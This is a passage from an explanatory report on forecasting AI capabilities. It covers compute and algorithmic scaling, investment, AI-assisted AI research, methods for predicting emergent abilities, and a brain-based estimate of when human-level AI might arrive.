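| Model family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain in efficiency |
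|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times |

Each family has only four models. Small differences in k become very large differences in efficiency because k divides the exponent. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out. For a forecast, the direct gain in capability is more useful than the efficiency multiplier because its uncertainty is fivefold rather than fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) when compute is held constant.

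The studies also measure different things. Training a model to follow instructions can make it far more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a measure based on text prediction misses most of that gain. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model 100 times its size.

Researchers also disagree about whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. Some important methods seem to help little in small models but a lot in large ones, so developers may need large experiments to find them. Some analysts, however, think limited compute would not slow algorithmic progress much.

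Algorithmic progress has also needed many more people. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, though not all of them do research. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, steady progress requires a workforce that keeps multiplying. Another tenfold increase would take OpenAI to 30,000 people, and its rivals recruit from the same pool. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours expects growth in the number of researchers to slow in the early 2030s.

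### What a slowdown in compute would do

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year. If both trends continue but leading developers stop gaining a larger share of the world's chips, their compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3) instead of fivefold.

The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of 2.2 is 0.79, so the yearly gain from compute falls by about half. With Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168, it falls from 0.27 units to 0.13. The effect on overall progress depends on the algorithms. The last column of this table converts capability to time horizons using the same researchers' method.

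| Scenario | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Total per year | Doubling time of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5 times a year | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 4.0 months |
| Compute grows 2.2 times; algorithms unaffected | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 5.2 months |
| Compute grows 2.2 times; algorithmic gain also halves | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 8.0 months |

Over two years, time horizons would grow about 64-fold in the first scenario, 24-fold in the second and eightfold in the third. Even eightfold growth would be rapid by most standards. Slower growth in compute would delay reaching a given threshold, but it would not by itself cause a plateau.

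The total in the first row is close to the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues observed. This does not confirm the model, because they calculated the algorithmic gain as the part of the total that compute did not explain. The split between compute and algorithms is also uncertain. In the second scenario, overall progress slows by 24% with the average k, 17% with the Llama 3.1 figures and 28% with the Llama 2 figures.

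*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the more pessimistic assumption that when growth in compute slows, growth in time horizons slows proportionally. It applies this rule to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030 and finds that the delays are longest for long tasks and for high reliability. But compute and algorithms improved together throughout the period the data covers, so the data can't show what would happen if only one of them slowed.

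### What heavy investment proves

Companies will spend close to $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, according to You. That is almost 1% of world economic output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

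Spending on AI compute contributes to further progress, whatever the motive behind it. Many investors in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost money, but many of the lines they paid for still got built. Similarly, AI investors could be wrong about profits and still pay for the compute that makes the next models better.

Investment is also evidence of what informed people believe. Executives at AI companies see unreleased models and internal test results, and they are risking a great deal of money. But a large investment doesn't require a high probability of success. A company that thinks it has a 10% chance of earning $3 trillion has good reason to spend $200 billion.

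Companies may also invest to protect what they already have. If a search company fears that a rival's AI will take its customers, it may match the rival's spending even if it doubts that AI will improve much. Each company's investment then gives the others a reason to invest, so heavy spending by five companies doesn't reflect five independent judgements about AI progress. Those who sell chips, models or shares gain when other people are optimistic about AI, so their public statements deserve less weight than their spending.

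Companies can also justify building data centres without believing that AI will become much more capable, because they can earn money from today's models, including a competitor's. xAI, for example, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May (You, 2026), which suggests that customers wanted more computation than suppliers could provide. This is good evidence of present demand, but weaker evidence about what AI systems will be able to do in 2030.

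Revenue will help determine how long the spending lasts. 80,000 Hours estimates that leading AI developers' revenue is around $100 billion a year, and that it grew 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. If it tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion in about two years.

Even that might not pay for compute to keep growing at its past rate. Once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, their spending must grow about 2.7 times a year for compute to grow fourfold a year, after allowing for better chips. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029. You concludes that the current growth in compute can't last unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. He does not expect progress to stop, because companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of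 chips. Regulation or a deliberate pause could also slow developers down, even if chips and money remained available.

### AI that does AI research

AI systems might relieve the shortage of researchers. If they could replace researchers, a company could increase its workforce by running more copies, and better systems would help build still better ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both aim for this.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The increase is striking even if the ratings are generous, provided the models used the same standard for both months. But the work Claude led may have been much easier than the rest. If that 26% of the work used to take 26% of staff time and now took none,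 research and development would go at most about 1.35 times as fast, though Claude's help with the other 74% could add to this.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

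Employees' estimates suggest larger effects. According to 80,000 Hours, the estimated speed-up in coding in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers believed they had worked faster. Other trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, found that AI assistants raised the rate of completed tasks by 26%. All of these trials used much weaker tools than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence about the unreliability of surveys than about the current speed-up.

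Faster coding speeds up only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, a fourfold speed-up makes the whole job 1.6 times as fast, and a twentyfold speed-up makes it 1.9 times as fast. The other half is spent on tasks like choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues did badly at some of the judgements this work requires.

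When one advance helps researchers make others, the total progress depends on how strong this feedback is. Suppose an initial advance leads to further advances worth a fraction f of the first, and each of those helps in the same way. If the initial advance counts as 1, the total is 1 + f + f² + …, which equals 1/(1 − f) when f is below 1.

| Feedback strength f | Total progress from an initial advance of 1 |
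|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No limit in this model |

When f is near 1, a small error in it changes the result enormously, so a forecaster needs a much better estimate than a staff survey can provide. The value of f may also rise over time as systems learn to do more of the work, and fall as the easier discoveries run out.

Limited compute could keep f low, because researchers have to test new methods and large tests need many chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls this one of the strongest objections to runaway progress but concludes that it is not convincing. Better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. But if some methods show their value only at full scale, small experiments won't find them.

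The feedback should eventually show up in the pace of progress. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of that pace in its own data. METR's later estimate of a near-doubling is compatible with this, given its wide margin of error. The slow growth that Naam sees in OpenAI's internal work is evidence against a strong feedback loop already operating, but not against a weak one that might strengthen later.

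A clear acceleration in capabilities could come from faster growth in compute rather than from AI research. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, much faster than its long-run trend. A good part of that compute served customers, but the faster growth could also have sped up progress in Anthropic's models. To attribute an acceleration to AI research, a forecaster would need to see capabilities rise faster than compute growth alone can explain. The companies that could show this do not publish how much compute they use to train their models.

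## Predicting abilities that appear suddenly

If AI companies published their compute, outsiders could predict the next model's average error on text, called the loss, fairly well. They still couldn't tell which new tasks the model could do, because scaling laws describe only the loss, and a particular ability can improve suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

The loss is an average over every token in a text, and any one ability may matter for very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99. Its average loss over the whole text, which might be around 2, falls by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice on the loss curve even though the model has learned to add.

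### Abilities that seemed to need a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022). They collected dozens of examples from earlier work. In each, the score stayed near chance as models grew, then rose well above it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

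| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion weights | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Recognising whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

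These thresholds are rough because PaLM's next smaller version used about a tenth of the compute, and the last ability could have arrived gradually anywhere in that gap. Thresholds also vary between model families, as LaMDA needed over four times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do the same arithmetic. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds.

The word-meaning test is a warning against explaining failures too early. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded with much the same architecture as GPT-3 and about ten times the compute. But a list of emergent abilities contains only the tasks on which scaling eventually worked. In 2022, the largest models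 still scored at chance on dozens of other tasks, and the data didn't show which of them scaling would solve next.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has n tokens and earns a point only when all of them are right, the expected score is roughly

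accuracy ≈ p^n

The same arithmetic applies to a task with n steps.

| Success rate per step | Whole task of 10 steps | Whole task of 50 steps | Average number of correct steps out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% | 40 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 45 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 47.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 49.5 |

If the four rows were four generations of a model, the last column would show steady improvement. On whole 50-step tasks, the first two generations would look incapable, the third would succeed occasionally, and the fourth would succeed more than half the time. A small test can make the jump look even sharper. On 200 such tasks, the second generation would score zero more than a third of the time, although its true success rate is about 1 in 200.

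Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for fully correct answers, but performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on fully correct answers.

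They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on it appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point if the model rates the correct option most likely. That percentage would be more informative if we also knew how many of the tests without jumps used the same two rules. For a more direct test, the researchers rescored multiple-choice answers from Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

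### What a smoother score leaves open

A user needs the whole task done, and an agent that gets 47 of 50 steps right in a bank transfer may still send the money to the wrong account. The skill behind a task can therefore improve gradually while the useful ability arrives abruptly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether such an ability should still count as emergent. For forecasters, it matters more whether the gradual improvement in the skill can be used to predict the abrupt improvement in completing the task.

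Per-step success rates can predict success on whole tasks only if we know how the errors combine. The formula p^n assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Suppose half of a set of 50-step tasks are easy for a model, with a 99% success rate per step, and half are hard, with 81%. The average per step is still 90%, but the model completes about 30% of the tasks, almost 60 times the 0.5% in the table. METR's data show this kind of unevenness, since systems often succeed every time on one task and fail every time on another of similar length. Before relying on the formula, a forecaster should multiply the measured per-step success rates and compare the result with how often systems complete the whole task.

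Multiplying the chances of getting each step right also can't explain a jump on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct answer all began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, possibly because a model can learn early on that the answer will be A, B, C or D, but learn enough to tell which only much later. Smoother scoring removed the jumps in LaMDA's results but not in these, so the choice of scoring explains only some cases of emergence.

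Some thresholds may come from the structure of the model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule would not remove this limit. But modern models have many layers and can write out intermediate steps, so it is unclear how often such a limit matters in ordinary work. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which suggests a real reorganisation inside the model. However, none of these measures is a score on a useful task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as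 contested.

### Counting very rare successes

If a model scores zero only because the test allowed too few attempts, a forecaster can keep sampling answers until the model succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues call their version of this method PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024). The model generates answers to a question, a program checks each one, and the sampling stops after one or two correct answers. The success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per question, the method can detect abilities that an ordinary test would record as absent.

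Hu and colleagues object to replacing the score people care about with a smoother one, so they try to predict the original score directly. From the scaling law for loss, they derive the formula

P = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where P is the success rate, N is the number of weights, and c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log P) = log c − α·log N

If the formula holds, plotting its left side against log N gives a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to larger models. The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion weights. They fitted the formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion weights and predicted the success rate of the largest.

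| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract includes only the best of the four results, 0.05%. Even the 19% error is small for an ability that shows up about once in 400 attempts, but the experiment tested predictions only a short way ahead. The largest model had 1.6 times as many weights as the largest one used in the fit, and took about 2.6 times as much compute. Its success rates were all below 6%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the line continues up to a level that people could rely on.

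Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that required picking up deliberately odd patterns from a few examples. On five of them, the line bent because success rose faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge the line's shape.

Needing many correct steps doesn't explain this acceleration. If each step follows the formula at its own pace, improvement slows, because the easy steps drive the early gains and the hardest step later limits the model. The researchers suggest that a model may contain several separate mechanisms for solving the same problem. A mechanism that is useless in small models but improves quickly with size could become the main one in larger models, and a forecast from small models would miss it. The researchers call their check of this hypothesis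 superficial because it shows only that a curve with two mechanisms fits the data better.

PassUntil also requires a reliable checker and a task on which guessing almost never works. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, which hides any rare success based on knowledge. Cost also limits sampling on long tasks. Epoch AI budgeted $300 per attempt in its test of Erdős problems. At that rate, 100,000 attempts at one problem would cost $30 million.

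### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) look for early signs of an ability by training weak models on the task itself. These models score at chance when given a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and more training examples make it appear in weaker models still. By fine-tuning on smaller and smaller sets of examples, the researchers can estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability with almost no extra training.

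They describe a model's score with the formula

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

where L is its pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is how quickly the score rises after the threshold. E is the loss at which the ability appears. It depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

After estimating the constants, the researchers set D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict E for models without fine-tuning.

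The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks with the OpenLLaMA models. They fit it using only saved versions of the 3-billion-weight model, then compared the predictions with the 7-billion and 13-billion models, which did acquire the abilities. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). They then removed the later versions of the small model to test how early the method would have worked. Depending on the benchmark, it could predict ahead by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3 in compute.

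They then tried a harder case, APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. None of the three LLaMA 2 models they tested solved more than 0.16% of the problems. The method put the threshold at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because the largest of the three models has 70 billion. The 0.1-nat tolerance can also be too loose to pin down the required size. Going from 70 to 325 billion weights lowers the predicted loss by about 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats at that scale could put the required size off by a factor of about three or more.

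Larger models had already succeeded on all four benchmarks, so the tests don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never arrives. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or just brings out something it could already do. They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. A few hundred examples can teach a model the format and methods of a maths problem, but probably not how to run a month-long project.

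### From training loss to task scores

Snell and colleagues used loss instead of model size because models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, whatever their size. This suggests forecasting in two stages, first using a scaling law to predict loss from compute, then using a curve fitted to existing models to predict the task score from loss.

The second stage often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly improved.

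The results also depended on seemingly harmless choices. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure each model's loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues switched that text from web pages to computer code, the training dataset that had looked better for one question-answering task now looked worse. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. One project found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because its models' losses were too similar to show one.

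The 39% comes from small models in one project, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. The researchers say some of the irregularity came from the experiments and might disappear with better ones. But a forecaster who has not checked a particular task has no good reason to assume it belongs to the predictable minority.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, trained on the histories of other models' training runs. NeuNeu predicts a model's scores over the last 80% of a run from its scores over the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true future loss.

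These averages mean little unless the reader knows how much the scores varied. The table compares both methods with a forecaster who always guesses the average score from earlier runs.

| Task | Always guessing the average | S-shaped formula | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) | 6.6 points | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
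| Exam questions (MMLU) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On MMLU, the formula was hardly better than guessing the average. NeuNeu nearly halved the error there and did very well on HellaSwag, but improved much less on the yes-or-no questions. When the test models' architectures and training data differed from those in the earlier runs, the formula's error was about four times as high. NeuNeu handled the change better, although the researchers had trained it only on runs of models with up to a billion weights and tested it on models with up to 12 billion.

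However, its forecasts are only available once a fifth of the training run is complete. In a two-month run, the developer would get a forecast after about 12 days, which is useful for deciding whether to continue. The method doesn't help outsiders who want to know about models that nobody has started to train.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Loss is a much better guide to the abilities of models that learned from the same data, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Such models have the same abilities if they have the same pretraining loss, even when they differ in size or architecture. The paper takes this mainly from earlier work and checks it on a few simple tasks with two versions of the transformer, which followed a common trend.

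The rule helps a developer compare designs. A design that needs less compute to reach each level of loss should also need less compute to reach each ability, and the developer can know this without knowing what the abilities will be. But a forecaster can't use the rule to predict which abilities a model will have at a loss of, say, 1.7. The rule also stops working when the training data changes, and developers usually change their data from one generation of models to the next.

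The study also found a problem with the first stage of the forecast, from compute to loss. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. The researchers saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Separate estimates of the law then agreed well near the data but diverged when extended to much larger models, because small errors in the estimated floor of the loss become large errors in the forecast.

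### Why new post-training methods break the forecasts

Pretraining loss and pretraining compute are fixed before post-training begins. If two companies start from the same base model and one trains its copy to reason, the two models will have very different abilities despite having the same pretraining loss and compute. In the step table, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises success on 50-step tasks from 8% to 61%. A better post-training method could produce that gain without more pretraining, so no curve based on pretraining would predict it.

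In one of the examples that Wei and colleagues collected, training models to follow written instructions seemed to help only at around 100 billion weights, and it made models with 8 billion or fewer perform worse. Soon afterwards, another team got the benefit in smaller models with a different architecture, so the apparent threshold had depended on the method.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, try to include post-training in the forecast. They collected benchmark scores for thousands of finished models, mostly ones that anyone can download. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed, as a measure of what good post-training can achieve. An S-shaped curve described well how this score changes with compute. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the curve gave 83% on a test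 of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, which cover expert knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models under the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the curve kept rising over time, so newer models could reach higher scores with the same pretraining compute.

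This fits the results of comparing base models with finished ones. Base models were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests, so post-training had little left to add, but they were far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. Forecasts from pretraining are therefore least reliable in the areas where post-training contributes most, and post-training has recently driven much of the progress in those areas.

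Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only within the range of compute already observed. Their example, 10^24 FLOP, is about 500 times smaller than the largest known training run. A boundary that stays stable for three months is therefore good evidence about how the next group of ordinary models will perform, but weak evidence about the next frontier model. They point out that a new kind of training method would show up as more models above the old boundary than expected, but by then the forecast would already have failed.

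A forecaster can partly prepare for this by treating a forecast from pretraining as an estimate of the least that developers could get from a model, since better post-training could raise its performance. Repeated sampling helps to show how much improvement is possible, because training can build on rare successes that a computer can check. Sudden improvement is therefore more likely on a problem that a base model solves once in 1,000 attempts than on one it never solves.

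### How far ahead forecasters can see

The lead these methods give is easier to judge in months than in compute. If the compute of leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, a method that predicts abilities ahead by a factor of m in compute gives a lead of 12 × ln(m)/ln(5) months.

| Method and task | Factor in compute | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling: short programs and puzzles | 2.6 | 7 months |
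| Fine-tuning: everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 | 5 months |
| Fine-tuning: judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 | 6 months |
| Fine-tuning: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 | 10 months |
| Fine-tuning: exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 | 11 months |

These leads are optimistic because they depend on the methods working as well on frontier models as they did on small ones, and on the amount of compute being the only thing that changes from one generation to the next. If growth in compute slowed to 2.2 times a year, the leads would roughly double, but so would the time in which a new training method could invalidate them.

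Forecasters can predict an ability much further ahead once smaller models have some measurable success at it. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its compute, a gap that corresponds to more than four years of growth. The smaller models already had these abilities to some degree. Hu, Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose how it made the predictions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not predict certain other abilities.

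Forecasts are therefore most likely to succeed for knowledge tests and for short tasks that a computer can check and that current models sometimes complete. Forecasting these six months ahead is reasonable if developers keep using similar training methods. In mathematics, a forecast based only on pretraining compute will probably be too low, because post-training has kept raising what models achieve with the same pretraining compute.

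For longer work, such as a cyberattack with 50 stages, it is more practical to score each stage separately. A small rise in the success rate per stage, from 90% to 95%, could take the whole attack from almost never working to working about one time in 13. A security agency that waited for the first complete success would lose most of its warning time. However, nobody has shown that this calculation accurately predicts when agents will be able to complete such work. If errors cluster in certain tasks, the whole attack could succeed much earlier than the average success rate per stage suggests.

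None of these methods can predict when AI systems will gain an ability like choosing a research question worth years of work. That ability has no automatic checker, no large set of examples for fine-tuning and no agreed list of steps, so a forecaster has to start from what the work requires.

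## Judging claims that current methods lack something essential

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that past scores are often the better guide to how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do to some degree. For tasks it can't do at all, or does very badly, he thinks first-principles estimates, which start from what a task requires, are much better. Many forecasters instead assume that an ability no system has shown any sign of will stay out of reach for a long time. Those who use only past scores tend to foresee better versions of today's systems, while Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks that today's systems can't perform.

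In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in the previous 20 years. At the pace their answers implied, the rest would take a century or more. For example, if the field had covered 10% in 20 years, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years. The method assumes that the pace stays constant and that experts can tell what fraction of an unsolved problem they have solved.

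People make the same mistake in planning. If an organisation designs a five-year project in which AI writes the code and people set the strategy, it assumes that AI will get better at coding without learning strategy. In 2023, some people worked hard to learn the phrasing that got the best results from language models. Within a couple of years, the models understood plain requests well enough that this skill had lost most of its value.

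### Forecasts that described the present

Erdil's first historical case is an influential 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne on which jobs computers could take over. They wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could write rules for, so they expected automation where people could specify a problem and measure success. Neural networks soon learned tasks for which nobody had written rules. But Frey and Osborne were partly right about where progress would come, though for a different reason. AI has recently advanced fastest where a computer can measure success, because developers can use that measurement as a reward in training.

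Between 2012 and 2019, most successful AI systems learned from labelled examples to predict a label or a number. Economists began to describe AI as "prediction machines" and asked what would happen when prediction became cheap. A language model is also literally a prediction machine, since it predicts the next token. The description was accurate, but it did not indicate that predicting text well enough would produce a system that could write software.

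The third case is the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could do. It omits answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities people talked about most by 2025. Erdil says some economists still make this mistake, citing Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on growth, which considers only tasks that existing systems could help with.

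Erdil chose these cases knowing how they turned out. They show that describing the present is a poor way to forecast a decade ahead, but they don't show that first-principles estimates do better. He mentions one such estimate, which can't be judged yet. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

### An estimate based on the human brain

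The human brain proves that a physical system can do every mental task that people do. Erdil uses it to list resources that should be enough to build a neural network with the same abilities:

1. About 10^15 FLOP per second to run the network, which is roughly how much computation researchers think the brain does.
2. About 10^24 FLOP to train it, because a person lives for about a billion (10^9) seconds by the age of 30.
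3. A good enough learning algorithm. Its description should take up much less than 100 megabytes, because the genome contains the instructions for building a brain. Finding it by an evolutionary search should take much less than 10^45 FLOP, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done.
4. As much training data as a person takes in over the same period.

Erdil says developers can already supply the computation and data for most tasks. Since AI still falls short of people in many areas, he concludes that its learning algorithms must be worse than the brain's. The forecast then depends on how long developers will take to find better ones.

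Erdil estimates that developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total by early 2025, and that this total would grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. Nobody knows how much they will need, so he spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the amount already used and 10^45. If they had used 10^s FLOP and the total grows by g orders of magnitude, the chance of success is

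P = g/(45 − s)

With s = 30 and g = 3, this gives 3/15, or 20%. Erdil then suggests halving the result in case the model is wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

### What the 20% depends on

We can find out which assumptions matter by changing them one at a time. These figures are all before the final halving.

| Assumption | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Start at 10^30, growth of 1,000-fold, upper limit of 10^45 | 20% |
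| Start at 10^26 | 16% |
| Growth of only tenfold | 7% |
| Upper limit of 10^35 | 60% |
| Upper limit of 10^60 | 10% |
| Probability falls steadily from the start to zero at 10^45 | 36% |
| Probability rises steadily from zero at the start to a peak at 10^45 | 4% |

The starting point and the figure for the brain hardly matter. Even if the brain did 100 times as much computation as Erdil assumes, 30 years of it would come to 10^26 FLOP, less than the 5 × 10^26 used to train Grok 4. The upper limit and the way he spreads the probability matter much more, and both are guesses. Evolution may have needed far less computation than physics allowed. It may also have been lucky, and a typical search might take much longer, because people could only ask this question on a planet where evolution succeeded.

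Another objection is that most of the compute Erdil counts went into training and running similar models, which is hardly a search for new algorithms. If only 1% of it counted as search, the starting point would fall from 10^30 to 10^28, but the chance would fall only from 20% to 18%. Slow growth in the compute used to test new ideas would matter much more, as the tenfold row shows.

The estimate is also hard to refute, because several years of failure would be only weak evidence against the model. If the total grows tenfold and nobody finds the algorithm, two of the three orders of magnitude expected by 2030 are still to come, out of the 14 that remain in the whole range. The chance of finding it by 2030 therefore falls only from 20% to 14%.

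Erdil thinks the true probability is well above 10% because developers don't have to match the brain's algorithm. They can use a worse one and make up for it with more compute, then spread the cost of training over every copy they run. Developers are already doing this, since Grok 4's training took 500 times the compute Erdil estimates for a human life. Nobody knows how far extra compute can make up for a worse algorithm, and Erdil doesn't estimate it.

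The same reasoning suggests a rough order in which AI might acquire abilities. Evolution had a very long time to improve perception and movement, so the brain probably has excellent algorithms for them. It had much less time to improve scientific reasoning. This is one explanation of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Erdil therefore expected AI to match people in science sooner than in physical work, whereas an influential study had treated a job's reliance on scientific skill as a sign that language models would struggle to automate it. AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 fits his prediction, but the availability of automatic checkers could explain that progress equally well.

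Such a rough model is most useful as a check on extreme confidence. For a 1,000-fold increase to have only a 0.1% chance of being enough, the range of possible requirements would have to cover 3,000 orders of magnitude. Anyone who gives odds that low needs a specific reason to think current research will fail.

### The case that an ingredient is missing

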